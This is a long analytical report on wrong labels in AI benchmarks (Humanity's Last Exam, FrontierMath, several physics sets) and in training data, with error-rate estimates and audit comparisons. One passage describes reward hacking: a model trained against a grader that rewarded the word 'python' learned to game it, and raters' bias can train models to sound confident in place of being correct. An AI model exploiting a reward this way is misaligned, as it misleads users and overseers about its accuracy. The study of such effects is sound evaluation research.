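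The better rule depends on why experts dissent. The organisers report several cases in which one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the label. Counting every dissent would record those labels as wrong because a reviewer was uninformed. But it can also happen that only one reviewer knows enough to see that a label is false, and requiring more dissenters would then hide a real error. So 25% could be too high, and 18% could be too low.

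The organisers also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. This matters less because FutureHouse's 29% covers answers that published evidence contradicts, not every answer for which it found no support. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

Another of the organisers' objections is stronger. In some multiple-choice questions, the task is to pick the most plausible option, and the organisers complain that outside reviewers looked for proof of the answer instead of comparing it with the alternatives. One question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The label is nectar. FutureHouse found no good evidence that snakeflies eat nectar, although it found records of related insects eating it. But most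 of the other options name plants or insects from New Zealand, and the contributor had ruled these out because snakeflies don't live there, so nectar could be the best option even if the evidence for it is weak.

Both sides have a stake in the result. The organisers were judging their own exam, and question writers helped decide whether their own questions were sound. FutureHouse builds the kind of agents that lose points when a label is wrong. But its conclusion is easier to check, because readers can look up the published evidence it cites.

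### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba have since reviewed all 2,500 items in the exam. They found 668 sound as released, revised 1,143, and could not decide on the remaining 689.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each item's question, answer and rationale separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and their answers helped identify suspicious labels. An item counted as sound only if reviewers had positive grounds for accepting both the question and the answer. Because this rule is demanding, the 668 items that passed are a minimum count of the sound ones, and the other 73% of the exam is not necessarily faulty.

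In the second stage, two teams of specialists independently proposed repairs, and models generated others. In-house experts chose or combined these proposals, changing as little as possible and keeping what the question was meant to test. They left an item undecided if judging it required unusual assumptions, or expertise or a decisive source they didn't have. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many items are undecided simply because they come from other fields, such as the humanities, where correctness is harder to establish.

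Many of the 1,143 revised items needed only a better rationale, so fewer than 1,143 had wrong answers. Changing a rationale doesn't affect a model's score, which depends on the question and the final answer. Zhai and colleagues therefore tested models separately on the text-only items whose question or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these items rose 38 points after the revisions, from 14% to 52%, compared with a 10-point rise on the full text-only exam.

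The share of items with a changed question or answer can be calculated from these two gains. If that share is *w* and a model gains 38 points on those items, it gains 38*w* points overall. An overall gain of 10 points means *w* is about 26%, and the scores of four other models give the same figure. If the share is the same for questions with images, about 650 of the 2,500 items had a changed question or answer, and the other 490 or so of the 1,143 revised items had only their rationale changed.

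Some of the 650 had correct answers too. In computer science, 95% of the defects in question wording involved notation or formatting. The share of defective answers that were wrong ranged from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

In biology and medicine, 38% of the items that failed the first stage had an invalid answer. If 73% of the field's items failed that stage, as in the exam as a whole, then 28% of all its answers were invalid. This is close to FutureHouse's figure of 29%, which also covers chemistry.

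### Were the mislabelled questions easier?

One of the corrected medical questions describes a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and asks where the damage is. The original label was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve originates. This is standard anatomy. With the right label, the question would probably have been too easy for the exam, because the models that screened it could have answered it.

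If the filter let in many questions like this one, mislabelled items should be easier than the rest once someone has corrected them. The published scores allow a rough test. The last column below is calculated from each model's score on the full exam, assuming that 26% of the items had a changed question or answer:

| Model | Changed items, original version | Changed items, corrected version | All other items |
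|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 24% |

All five models did better on the corrected items than on the others, and the difference was generally larger for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the corrected items right and 24% of the others. The selection effect predicts this, because an easy question could enter the exam only if it was mislabelled.

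There are other possible explanations. The last column includes the undecided items, and any wrong labels among them lower the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues also used a model in the repairs. They gave it earlier responses to the question and asked for a corrected answer, which could have pulled the new labels towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decision, but they saw these proposals, whereas Nahum and colleagues' experts judged blind. Some of the rise from 14% to 52% may therefore reflect agreement among models rather than better labels.

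At least one correction is debatable. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. The question is what fraction of the drafted words will be accepted if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because different calculation routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the theory because the probabilities are identical in both roles. But the question was about a check on a running system, where small rounding differences do occur. An auditor could reasonably call the question flawed because it doesn't specify whether to ignore them.

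### How many of the errors a model could detect

GPT-5.2 was right on 52% of the corrected items, which make up 26% of the text-only exam, so it agreed with a corrected version on 14% of all items. This share would equal *d* if every change had replaced a wrong label with the right one and the undecided items contained no label errors.

The real share is probably nearer 10%, because some of the changes affected only the wording of a question or the format of an answer, but such changes can't account for most of the total. In mathematics, the exam's largest subject, more than 92% of the questions that failed the first stage were still well posed, while 37% had an invalid answer. Most of the changes that affected mathematics scores must therefore have been to answers, and 89% of the defective answers were simply incorrect. Label errors among the undecided items would raise *d* again.

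FutureHouse released a validated set of 149 biology and chemistry questions that survived its audit. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 23% of them correctly and Grok 4 answered 30%. GPT-5 had scored 25% on the whole exam, so bad labels were not the main reason for its low score there.

If GPT-5 was equally accurate on the 29% of questions with contradicted answers, it gave the right answer to 23% of them, so *d* was about 7%. The same calculation gives 9% for Grok 4. Using the organisers' 18% instead of 29% lowers these figures to 4% and 5%. All four figures are probably too low if mislabelled questions are easier than correctly labelled ones. GPT-5.2 achieved 52% on corrected items, and at that accuracy *d* in these subjects would be between 9% and 15%.

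Even so, disagreement with GPT-5.2 was not enough to identify the errors, because the model disagreed with the label on 67% of the text-only questions. If *d* was 10%, its answer was right in only about 15% of those cases. In the audits of factual consistency, where models disagreed with far fewer labels, the confirmation rate was between 28% and about 90%.

A model's confidence can help narrow the search. On items whose question or answer was revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures how far its stated confidence departs from its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, so much of its apparent overconfidence had come from faulty items. But on questions with defective wording, the models' average confidence was 2 to 11 points lower before the repair than after it. High confidence in an answer that contradicts the label is therefore a better sign that the label is wrong,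 while low confidence may mean either that the question is flawed or that the model doesn't know the answer.

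## FrontierMath and physics benchmarks: answer keys re-checked in 2026

In 2026, reviewers found faults in about 40% or more of the questions in several of the hardest mathematics and physics benchmarks. Specialists had written most of these questions, but by then leading models could solve most of the sound ones, so a model's disagreement was a good reason to recheck the answer key. Neither of the two audits counts wrong labels separately from questions that lack a necessary assumption, so the share of wrong labels is lower than these figures by an unknown amount.

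### FrontierMath before and after the review

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher in the field several hours, and sometimes several days. The research group Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI and keeps nearly all the problems private. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an exact formula, and a second program checks the answer.

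Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7%, including fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the answer key or the checking program. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

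The picture changed the following spring. A notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. A month later it released version 2. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these counts:

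| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The May notice flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and Epoch AI changed or removed 147. Even if every flag was valid, about 30 more faulty problems were found between the notice and the release.

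The changelog doesn't give separate counts of problems with wrong answers, unclear statements and faulty checking programs. It also doesn't show how often the human reviewers overruled a flag, or how closely anyone checked the unflagged problems. Only twelve of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outsiders other than OpenAI can't work this out. OpenAI received the problems and solutions for all but 50 of the original 300 and for 30 of the 50 in Tier 4, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, an overview of the benchmark's history. As of mid-November, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed no further corrections.

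The commentator abvx writes in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* that GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors, and that a large share of them were lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct ideas transferred wrongly into the checking code. The piece cites no source, so it is weak evidence, though it fits Epoch AI's description of the errors as "small but critical".

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. No model could have come near those scores on version 1 without matching many faulty answers, because a model that solved every sound problem and matched none of the faulty answers would have scored 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4.

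The errors also distorted a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled more than 120 runs of various models and found that at least one run had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. It guessed that unlimited runs would raise this to at most 70%, allowed another 10% for problems with errors, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the time. That estimate now has little support, since 43% of the problems turned out to have errors, which could account for every problem that no model had solved. They probably don't account for all of them, because a model can match the recorded answer to a badly worded problem, and some sound problems must have been too hard in 2025.

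### Why the estimate rose from 7% to 42%

Part of the rise may come from what reviewers count as an error. The overview on systems-analysis.ru describes an early second review of 35 problems, which found two wrong answers, six missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. The two wrong answers give an error rate of 5.7%, close to the published estimates of 5% and 7%. If missing assumptions also count as errors, and the six were in other problems, the rate rises to 23%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches about 40%. The early sample would then be nearly compatible with the later figure. Epoch AI's 2025 definition of an error included fatal ambiguities, but a reviewer could easily have decided that a missing assumption wasn't fatal because any competent solver would guess it.

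Checking each problem more thoroughly raises the measured error rate, but checking all 350 problems instead of a random sample shouldn't, because the sample's error rate matches the full set's on average. Someone who reads through a long solution can miss a wrong sign, while someone who solves the problem independently will probably get a different answer and wonder why. Solving it independently takes hours or days per problem.

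Models made it much cheaper. They were useless for this in 2024, when none of the six models in the original FrontierMath paper solved even 2% of the problems. By June 2026, the best model solved almost nine in ten. When such a model gets a different answer, a mathematician can look for the exact step where the two solutions part, which is far easier than searching a whole solution for a mistake that may not exist. The answer format helps too. Epoch AI asked for problems with less than about a 1% chance of a correct guess, so if several attempts agree on an answer that isn't in the key, luck is an unlikely explanation. (A contributor commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* thinks the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are.)

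The timing suggests that the errors were found mainly because models got stronger. In October 2025, when the best score on a single run was 29%, 2% of the problems had known uncorrected errors. Eight months later, that share was 42% for largely the same problems. But nobody gave human reviewers the same amount of time without a model's help, so the effects of effort and ability can't be separated. Better models also make the same effort more productive. As for the definition, the early sample suggests that missing assumptions could explain up to 17 of the 35 points.

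This leaves a wide range for *d*, the share of problems where the label was wrong and a strong model was right. If a quarter of the faults were wrong answers, as in the early sample, about 10% of the labels in version 1 were wrong, and *d* would be about 9% for a model as accurate as Fable 5. If nearly all the faults were wrong answers, as the commentator's account implies, *d* could be as high as 37%.

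### Six physics benchmarks

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, published in September 2026, gives much more detail. It covered six benchmarks, leaving out questions with images. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics mostly contain exercises and exam questions from public sources. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics); CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory; and CritPt, whose challenges come from most areas of current research.

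For four of the six physics benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed only questions on which the original grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics, and one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered.

The reviewers classed each case as a benchmark error (a faulty question or reference answer), a grader error or a model error.

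| Benchmark | Questions tested | Reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

On the three public-source sets, 148 of the 152 rejections were benchmark or grader errors, and only four were the model's fault.

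Ansari and colleagues then removed the faulty questions from the first four sets, which cost the public-source sets 13, 26 and 18 questions. In the other two they repaired what they could, mostly by correcting an answer or stating an assumption. They re-tested the models with a language model as the grader. The last column below, calculated from the scores, shows how many questions GPT-5.6-Sol got right per attempt:

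| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Questions right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
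| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

The scores rose for different reasons. On HLE-Physics, the model's score rose by 31 points because the correction removed 86 questions, although the model got slightly fewer questions right than before. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, a better grader gave it credit for more than 50 additional answers. The gain on CMT-Benchmark came from repairs, since the grader did not change and only one question was dropped.

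Removing questions this way also favours GPT-5.6-Sol, because the reviewers looked for faults only in questions that model had failed. Any faulty question where its answer matched the label stayed in the set.

### Wrong answers and missing assumptions

Ansari and colleagues give examples of both wrong reference answers and missing assumptions. One wrong label comes from HLE-Physics. An observer looks at four distant stars and sees the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for the second observer's value of

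(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄),

where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4. The label is −√2.

This can't be right, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and so neither half of the fraction can be negative. The right answer follows from a fact of special relativity: going from one observer to the other multiplies 1 − cos θ for a pair of stars by one factor for each star. In the combination

[(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)] / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)]

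each star appears once above the line and once below. The factors cancel, and both observers get the same value. That value is 1, because all the angles are equal for the first observer. For the second observer, 1 − cos θ₁₂ = 1 − cos 90° = 1, and 1 − cos θ₂₃ = 1 − cos 135° = 1 + √2/2. The fraction in the question must therefore be

1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer, so the label error was detectable. According to the reviewer, the reference solution reaches the correct expression but makes an arithmetic error in the last step. That error would also have helped the question get into the exam, which accepted only questions that models appeared to fail.

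A PHYBench label fails a similar test. Two spacecraft move at equal speeds relative to a flowing medium, and an outside observer measures their speeds as *v*₁ and *v*₂. The question asks for the lowest possible speed of the medium. The reference formula always simplifies to zero, but the medium can be at rest only if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are equal.

Other questions omit information needed to determine a single answer. One PRISM-Physics item is about how long an electron took to reach a detector. It offers three times to choose from but gives no distance, speed or other data. The label is 33 nanoseconds, and GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient. A CritPt challenge requires the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins but doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a model can do the physics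 correctly and still give an answer that doesn't match the label.

Some cases fit both descriptions. One UGPhysics question is whether a particle on a spring can ever return to its resting position faster with less than the critical amount of friction. The label is "no", but the right answer is "yes", because a particle with less friction can reach the resting position sooner and overshoot it. The reviewer suspected that the author had meant "without overshooting", which would make the label right.

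When a benchmark question has an error, the model's answer can be wrong too. One CMT-Benchmark question asks which of four statements about a magnetic system are true. The label was (a) and (c), and the model chose (a) and (b). After an expert added the missing assumptions, the correct answer was (a), (b) and (c).

The 86 benchmark errors in HLE-Physics affect 43% of its 202 questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports a much lower rate of wrong or unphysical answers, 16 in 99 of the exam's physics questions (16%). If those 99 are typical, about 33 of the 202 questions have wrong answers, and most of the 86 errors are missing assumptions or other wording problems.

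CritPt is harder to interpret because its official answers are secret. The reviewers derived their own answers and scored GPT-5.6-Sol against them. Even before they repaired any problem statements, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they had reviewed, compared with an official 32.3% on all 70. The other 14 challenges can't explain the gap, because the official score on the 56 would be only 40% even if they included every official success.

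Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, citing grader errors they had found elsewhere. But they replaced both the answer key and the grader, so wrong official answers could explain part of the gap. The reviewers could also use AI tools, which might have moved some of their answers closer to the model's. Ansari and colleagues also describe a separate audit by Anthropic that corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements, after which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%.

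### Grader errors in practice

The number of correct answers a grader rejects depends mostly on the type of grader. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics compare answers using fixed rules, and 88 of their 130 rejections (68%) were grader errors. UGPhysics and HLE-Physics use graders that include a language model, and only 7 of their 120 rejections (6%) were errors.

Fixed scoring rules can fail even when the answers are practically identical. One part of a PRISM-Physics problem is to find the depth at which a diver has slowed to a tenth of the speed at which they entered the water. The model answered 5.76 m, and the reference answer was (5/2) ln 10 m, which is about 5.76 m. The other parts matched as well, but the model received a score of zero.

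A language model can also be too weak to grade answers reliably. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares two model graders, the benchmark's original Omni-Judge and the more capable GPT-5 mini, on answers to 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the dataset itself was not at fault.

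On the hardest problems, the choice of grader changed one model's score by 12 percentage points. Equivalent answers are harder to recognise at that level. One reference answer was the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) over *i* from 1 to *n*, and GPT-5 answered *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal for every *n*, but the mathematicians used a panel of models to help verify this.

The same 100 cases contained 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. If that share holds for all 338, at least 0.9% of the dataset has a bad label, even though a mathematician had already reviewed every problem statement twice. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals but leaves out (9, 2), for which *mn* − 1 is 17 and *m*² + *n*² is 85, or 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave the complete solution.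 GPT-5 mini marked that solution wrong because it had been told to treat the reference as correct, while Omni-Judge accepted it.

### What the rejections reveal about the error rate

Across the four sets in which the students reviewed only rejected answers, 95 of the 250 rejections were grader errors, so the model and the label didn't disagree. In the other 155 cases, the error was in the benchmark 143 times (92%) and in the model's answer 12 times. The confirmation rate, which counts only cases where the label is wrong and the model is right, must be below 92%, because many of the 143 questions had no single right answer.

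For HLE-Physics alone, the benchmark was at fault in 86 of 94 real disagreements with GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.2 was probably right in only about 15% of its disagreements with the labels on the whole exam's text-only questions. GPT-5.6-Sol is a stronger model, and it had up to five attempts at each question, so its occasional slips rarely counted as disagreements. The two figures also measure different things, because the HLE-Physics figure includes flawed questions even where the model's answer was no better than the label.

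The model's real mistakes were often misreadings. In one HLE-Physics question about particle physics diagrams, it correctly found three numbers, 48, 16 and 128. The question called for their sum, which the label gave correctly, but in all four attempts in a later test the model added their reciprocals instead.

The counts make the verdicts look more certain than they are. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third review then settled. In 34 of the 56, they disagreed about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, which affects the number of faulty questions but not the verdict on the model. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. The students could see the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI system, and both could have biased them in the model's favour. In HLE-Physics, 13 disputes were between a benchmark error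 and a model error. Even if all 13 were settled as benchmark errors and should have been model errors, the benchmark would still be at fault in 73 of the 98 rejections.

The counts of benchmark errors set an upper limit on *d*. When the label is wrong and the model is right, a competent grader marks the model's answer wrong, so nearly all such questions went to the reviewers. (The review could have missed a few on PHYBench and HLE-Physics, where it left out any question on which at least one of five attempts matched the label.) For GPT-5.6-Sol, *d* was therefore at most about 13% on PHYBench, 26% on PRISM-Physics, 18% on UGPhysics and 43% on HLE-Physics.

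The same percentages are lower limits on the share of questions with any fault. Nobody reviewed the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer, and some of those must be faulty. On UGPhysics, for example, 18 of the 22 reviewed questions were faulty, but nobody reviewed the other 78.

CMT-Benchmark gives an idea of how much this kind of review can miss, because experts checked all 50 questions and found 30 faulty. In four attempts before the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the label at least once on 36 questions and missed the other 14 every time. A review of only those 14 would have overlooked at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions. Most of the 16 probably lacked an assumption that the model happened to fill in as the author had intended. A review of rejected answers should miss fewer labels that are simply wrong, because to match one the model would have to repeat the author's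 mistake or have memorised the answer.

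## Error rates in the labels used for training

Error rates in training labels vary widely between datasets. In public datasets, auditors corrected or removed anywhere from under 1% of items, in a set of undergraduate biology questions, to 62%, in a set of database queries. Much less is known about the labels used to train leading chatbots, because companies keep most of them private. One of the few direct examinations of those labels dates from 2024.

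### ChatGPT answers that raters had called flawless

Chatbots learn partly from ratings. Paid contractors score answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. A rating acts as a factual label whenever it should depend on whether the answer is true. If an answer with a false claim gets top marks, training rewards the model for making that claim.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, checked ratings of this kind at OpenAI. They trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to write criticisms of answers, using mostly code into which contractors had inserted bugs. They ran it on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Whenever CriticGPT pointed to a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these reviews agreed that the problem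 substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

The 24% is a share of the answers the critic flagged, while the 6% is a share of all the answers the second contractors re-rated, so it doesn't follow that the critic found four times as many errors as a second person. If the critic flagged half of the answers, the confirmed problems would be 12% of the total, and if it flagged a tenth, 2.4%. The paper's account of the experiment doesn't include the share flagged. The flags were still a useful shortlist, although the critic sometimes invented problems and its criticisms may have persuaded some contractors too easily.

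Neither percentage measures factual errors alone, because a bug or an ignored instruction would also lower a rating. The 6% probably misses errors that two people in a row overlooked. In the same study, contractors typically spent about fifty minutes reviewing a piece of code and still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did.

A current model would presumably find more wrong labels, but companies have since published more about how they filter training answers than about how many were wrong.

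### How well people judge long factual answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a rater who misses one false claim may mislabel the whole answer. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each question, then added factual errors to one of them by hand. Three non-expert annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie.

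When the annotators chose a winner, they picked the answer without the added errors 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They declared a tie in 18% of judgements, so they chose the better answer in about 63% of all judgements and the worse one in 19%. Their true accuracy could be slightly higher, because GPT-4o mini may have made its own mistakes in the supposedly clean answer, and an annotator who noticed one and chose the other answer would have been marked wrong.

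With a short instruction to pick the better answer, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time, no better than people. A longer instruction, which also told it to write its own answer for comparison, raised this to 78%, and a system that looked up individual claims on the web reached about 81%. If a developer dropped the ties and used the annotators' choices as labels, 23% of the labels would be wrong. For a model that is right 81% of the time, the share of labels with detectable errors, *d*, would then be between 4% and 23%, or about 19% if people and the model erred independently.

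People's mistakes also follow a pattern. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several models to answer either with authority or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims.)

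Factual errors are even harder to see in overall ratings. In another experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Scores also correlated positively with assertiveness (0.68), though that could partly be because better answers sound more confident.

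A bias of this kind can do more damage than the same number of random mistakes, because a model can learn to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a grader rewarded any answer containing the word "python", whether or not it was correct. After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a sound grader. Similarly, when raters overlook false claims in confident prose, training can teach a model to sound confident instead of being right, though a confident tone earns reward much less reliably than "python" did in the experiment.

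### Answer keys for reinforcement learning

Developers can train a model without raters on questions that have a definite answer. The model attempts each question several times, a program compares its final answers with an answer key, and training rewards the attempts that match. The keys often come from exams, textbooks or websites, as MMLU's did.

The highest error rate, 62%, comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), in which researchers checked a random sample of 600 training items from BIRD. Each item is a question about a database, and its label is a query that should retrieve the answer. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 66% for the error rate. Models trained on the original items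 were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

However, BIRD is a poor guide to error rates in labels for ordinary facts, because writing a database query takes skill and knowledge of how the data are stored. Many questions are also ambiguous, so some of the 62% must be flawed questions.

Zhu and Kang also used GPT-5 Pro to check the keys to about 15,300 mathematics problems for missing answers. It found that 9% of the keys were incomplete, typically because a problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one. An incomplete key can make a program reject a correct answer, even though the answer it lists isn't false. The 9% probably overstates the rate in the full dataset, because the check covered only problems on which a small model's answer had differed from the key.

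*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's report on a reasoning model, attributes "considerable noise" in NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, to scanning and text extraction. Nvidia gave DeepSeek-R1 up to eight attempts at each problem and kept only the problems where its most common answer matched the answer key. Nvidia didn't report how many of the rejected keys were wrong.

Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026, *Aryabhata 2*) noticed wrong answer keys in the question bank of their employer, PhysicsWallah, an Indian exam-preparation company. They removed malformed questions, leaving 1.36 million in physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning. The open model GPT-OSS-120B attempted each one, and a second model judged whether its answer matched the key. About 80% matched on the first attempt, another 8% within four more attempts and another 4% within sixteen more.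 The company dropped the remaining 8%, which never matched.

That 8% isn't an error rate, because some of the questions were presumably sound but too hard for the model. Some wrong keys must also have passed, since a single match in 21 attempts was enough. A model that picks the option wrongly marked as correct in only 5% of its attempts has a 66% chance (1 − 0.95²¹) of matching the key at least once.

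### A comparison of training and test questions

*Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) audited both the training and test labels of SciKnowEval, a set of undergraduate science questions, so the two can be compared directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 independently reviewed every question. The researchers corrected an item when the models agreed on an answer that differed from the label, and removed it when the models disagreed with each other.

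| Result | Training questions (3,901) | Test questions (434) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong option marked as correct | 28 (0.7%) | 5 (1.2%) |
| No correct option | 68 (1.7%) | 7 (1.6%) |
| Models disagreed, item removed | 177 (4.5%) | 21 (4.8%) |
| Total | 273 (7.0%) | 33 (7.6%) |

The paper describes the test questions as far less affected, but that is true only of the counts. The rates are almost the same.

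One wrong label gives the molar mass of proline, an amino acid, as 118.15 grams per mole, when the correct option was 115.15. Most of the errors were in physics, where the researchers corrected or removed 27% of the training questions, compared with less than 1% in biology. In some physics items, part of the question had ended up among the options and become the label, a formatting error that any competent reader would notice.

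Nine people later checked 100 items from the cleaned data and judged 99.3% of the answers correct on average. If those items came from the whole cleaned dataset, only two or three would have been corrected ones, so the result is weak evidence that the corrections were right. The audit also missed any wrong label that both models accepted.

### Training labels written by models

Developers increasingly use models to write labels, and these labels can be much less reliable than those copied from exam keys. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and a program used them to calculate the score that became the label. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin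 with albumin, or where the program had counted a symptom twice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated the scores five times, with web search and without access to the original labels, and a result was generally accepted if at least four runs agreed. Of the 1,047 test labels, 220 differed from the new result by more than 5%, and another 66 were for scores that, according to Gemini, couldn't be calculated from the notes. Together these are 27% of the test set. Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed items, mostly without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 74% of cases, and the original labels did in 20%.

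If the 74% holds for all 220 disputed values, Gemini was right and the label was wrong on about 16% of the test items. This estimate is rough because the physicians saw only the largest disagreements and only one physician judged each item.

Ye and colleagues also recalculated about half of the 10,053 training labels. They don't give an overall error rate, but Gemini marked 5.7% of the scores it settled as impossible to calculate, compared with 7.4% in the test set. The same process produced both sets of labels, so the two sets probably have similar rates of wrong values too.

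The wrong labels affected training. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original labels and another on Gemini's. On the 50 items that the physicians had judged, the copy trained on Gemini's labels was right 52% of the time, compared with 38% for the other. Those items exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers had chosen them for their large disagreements. But Nahum and colleagues also saw a gain after correcting training labels on the consistency datasets.

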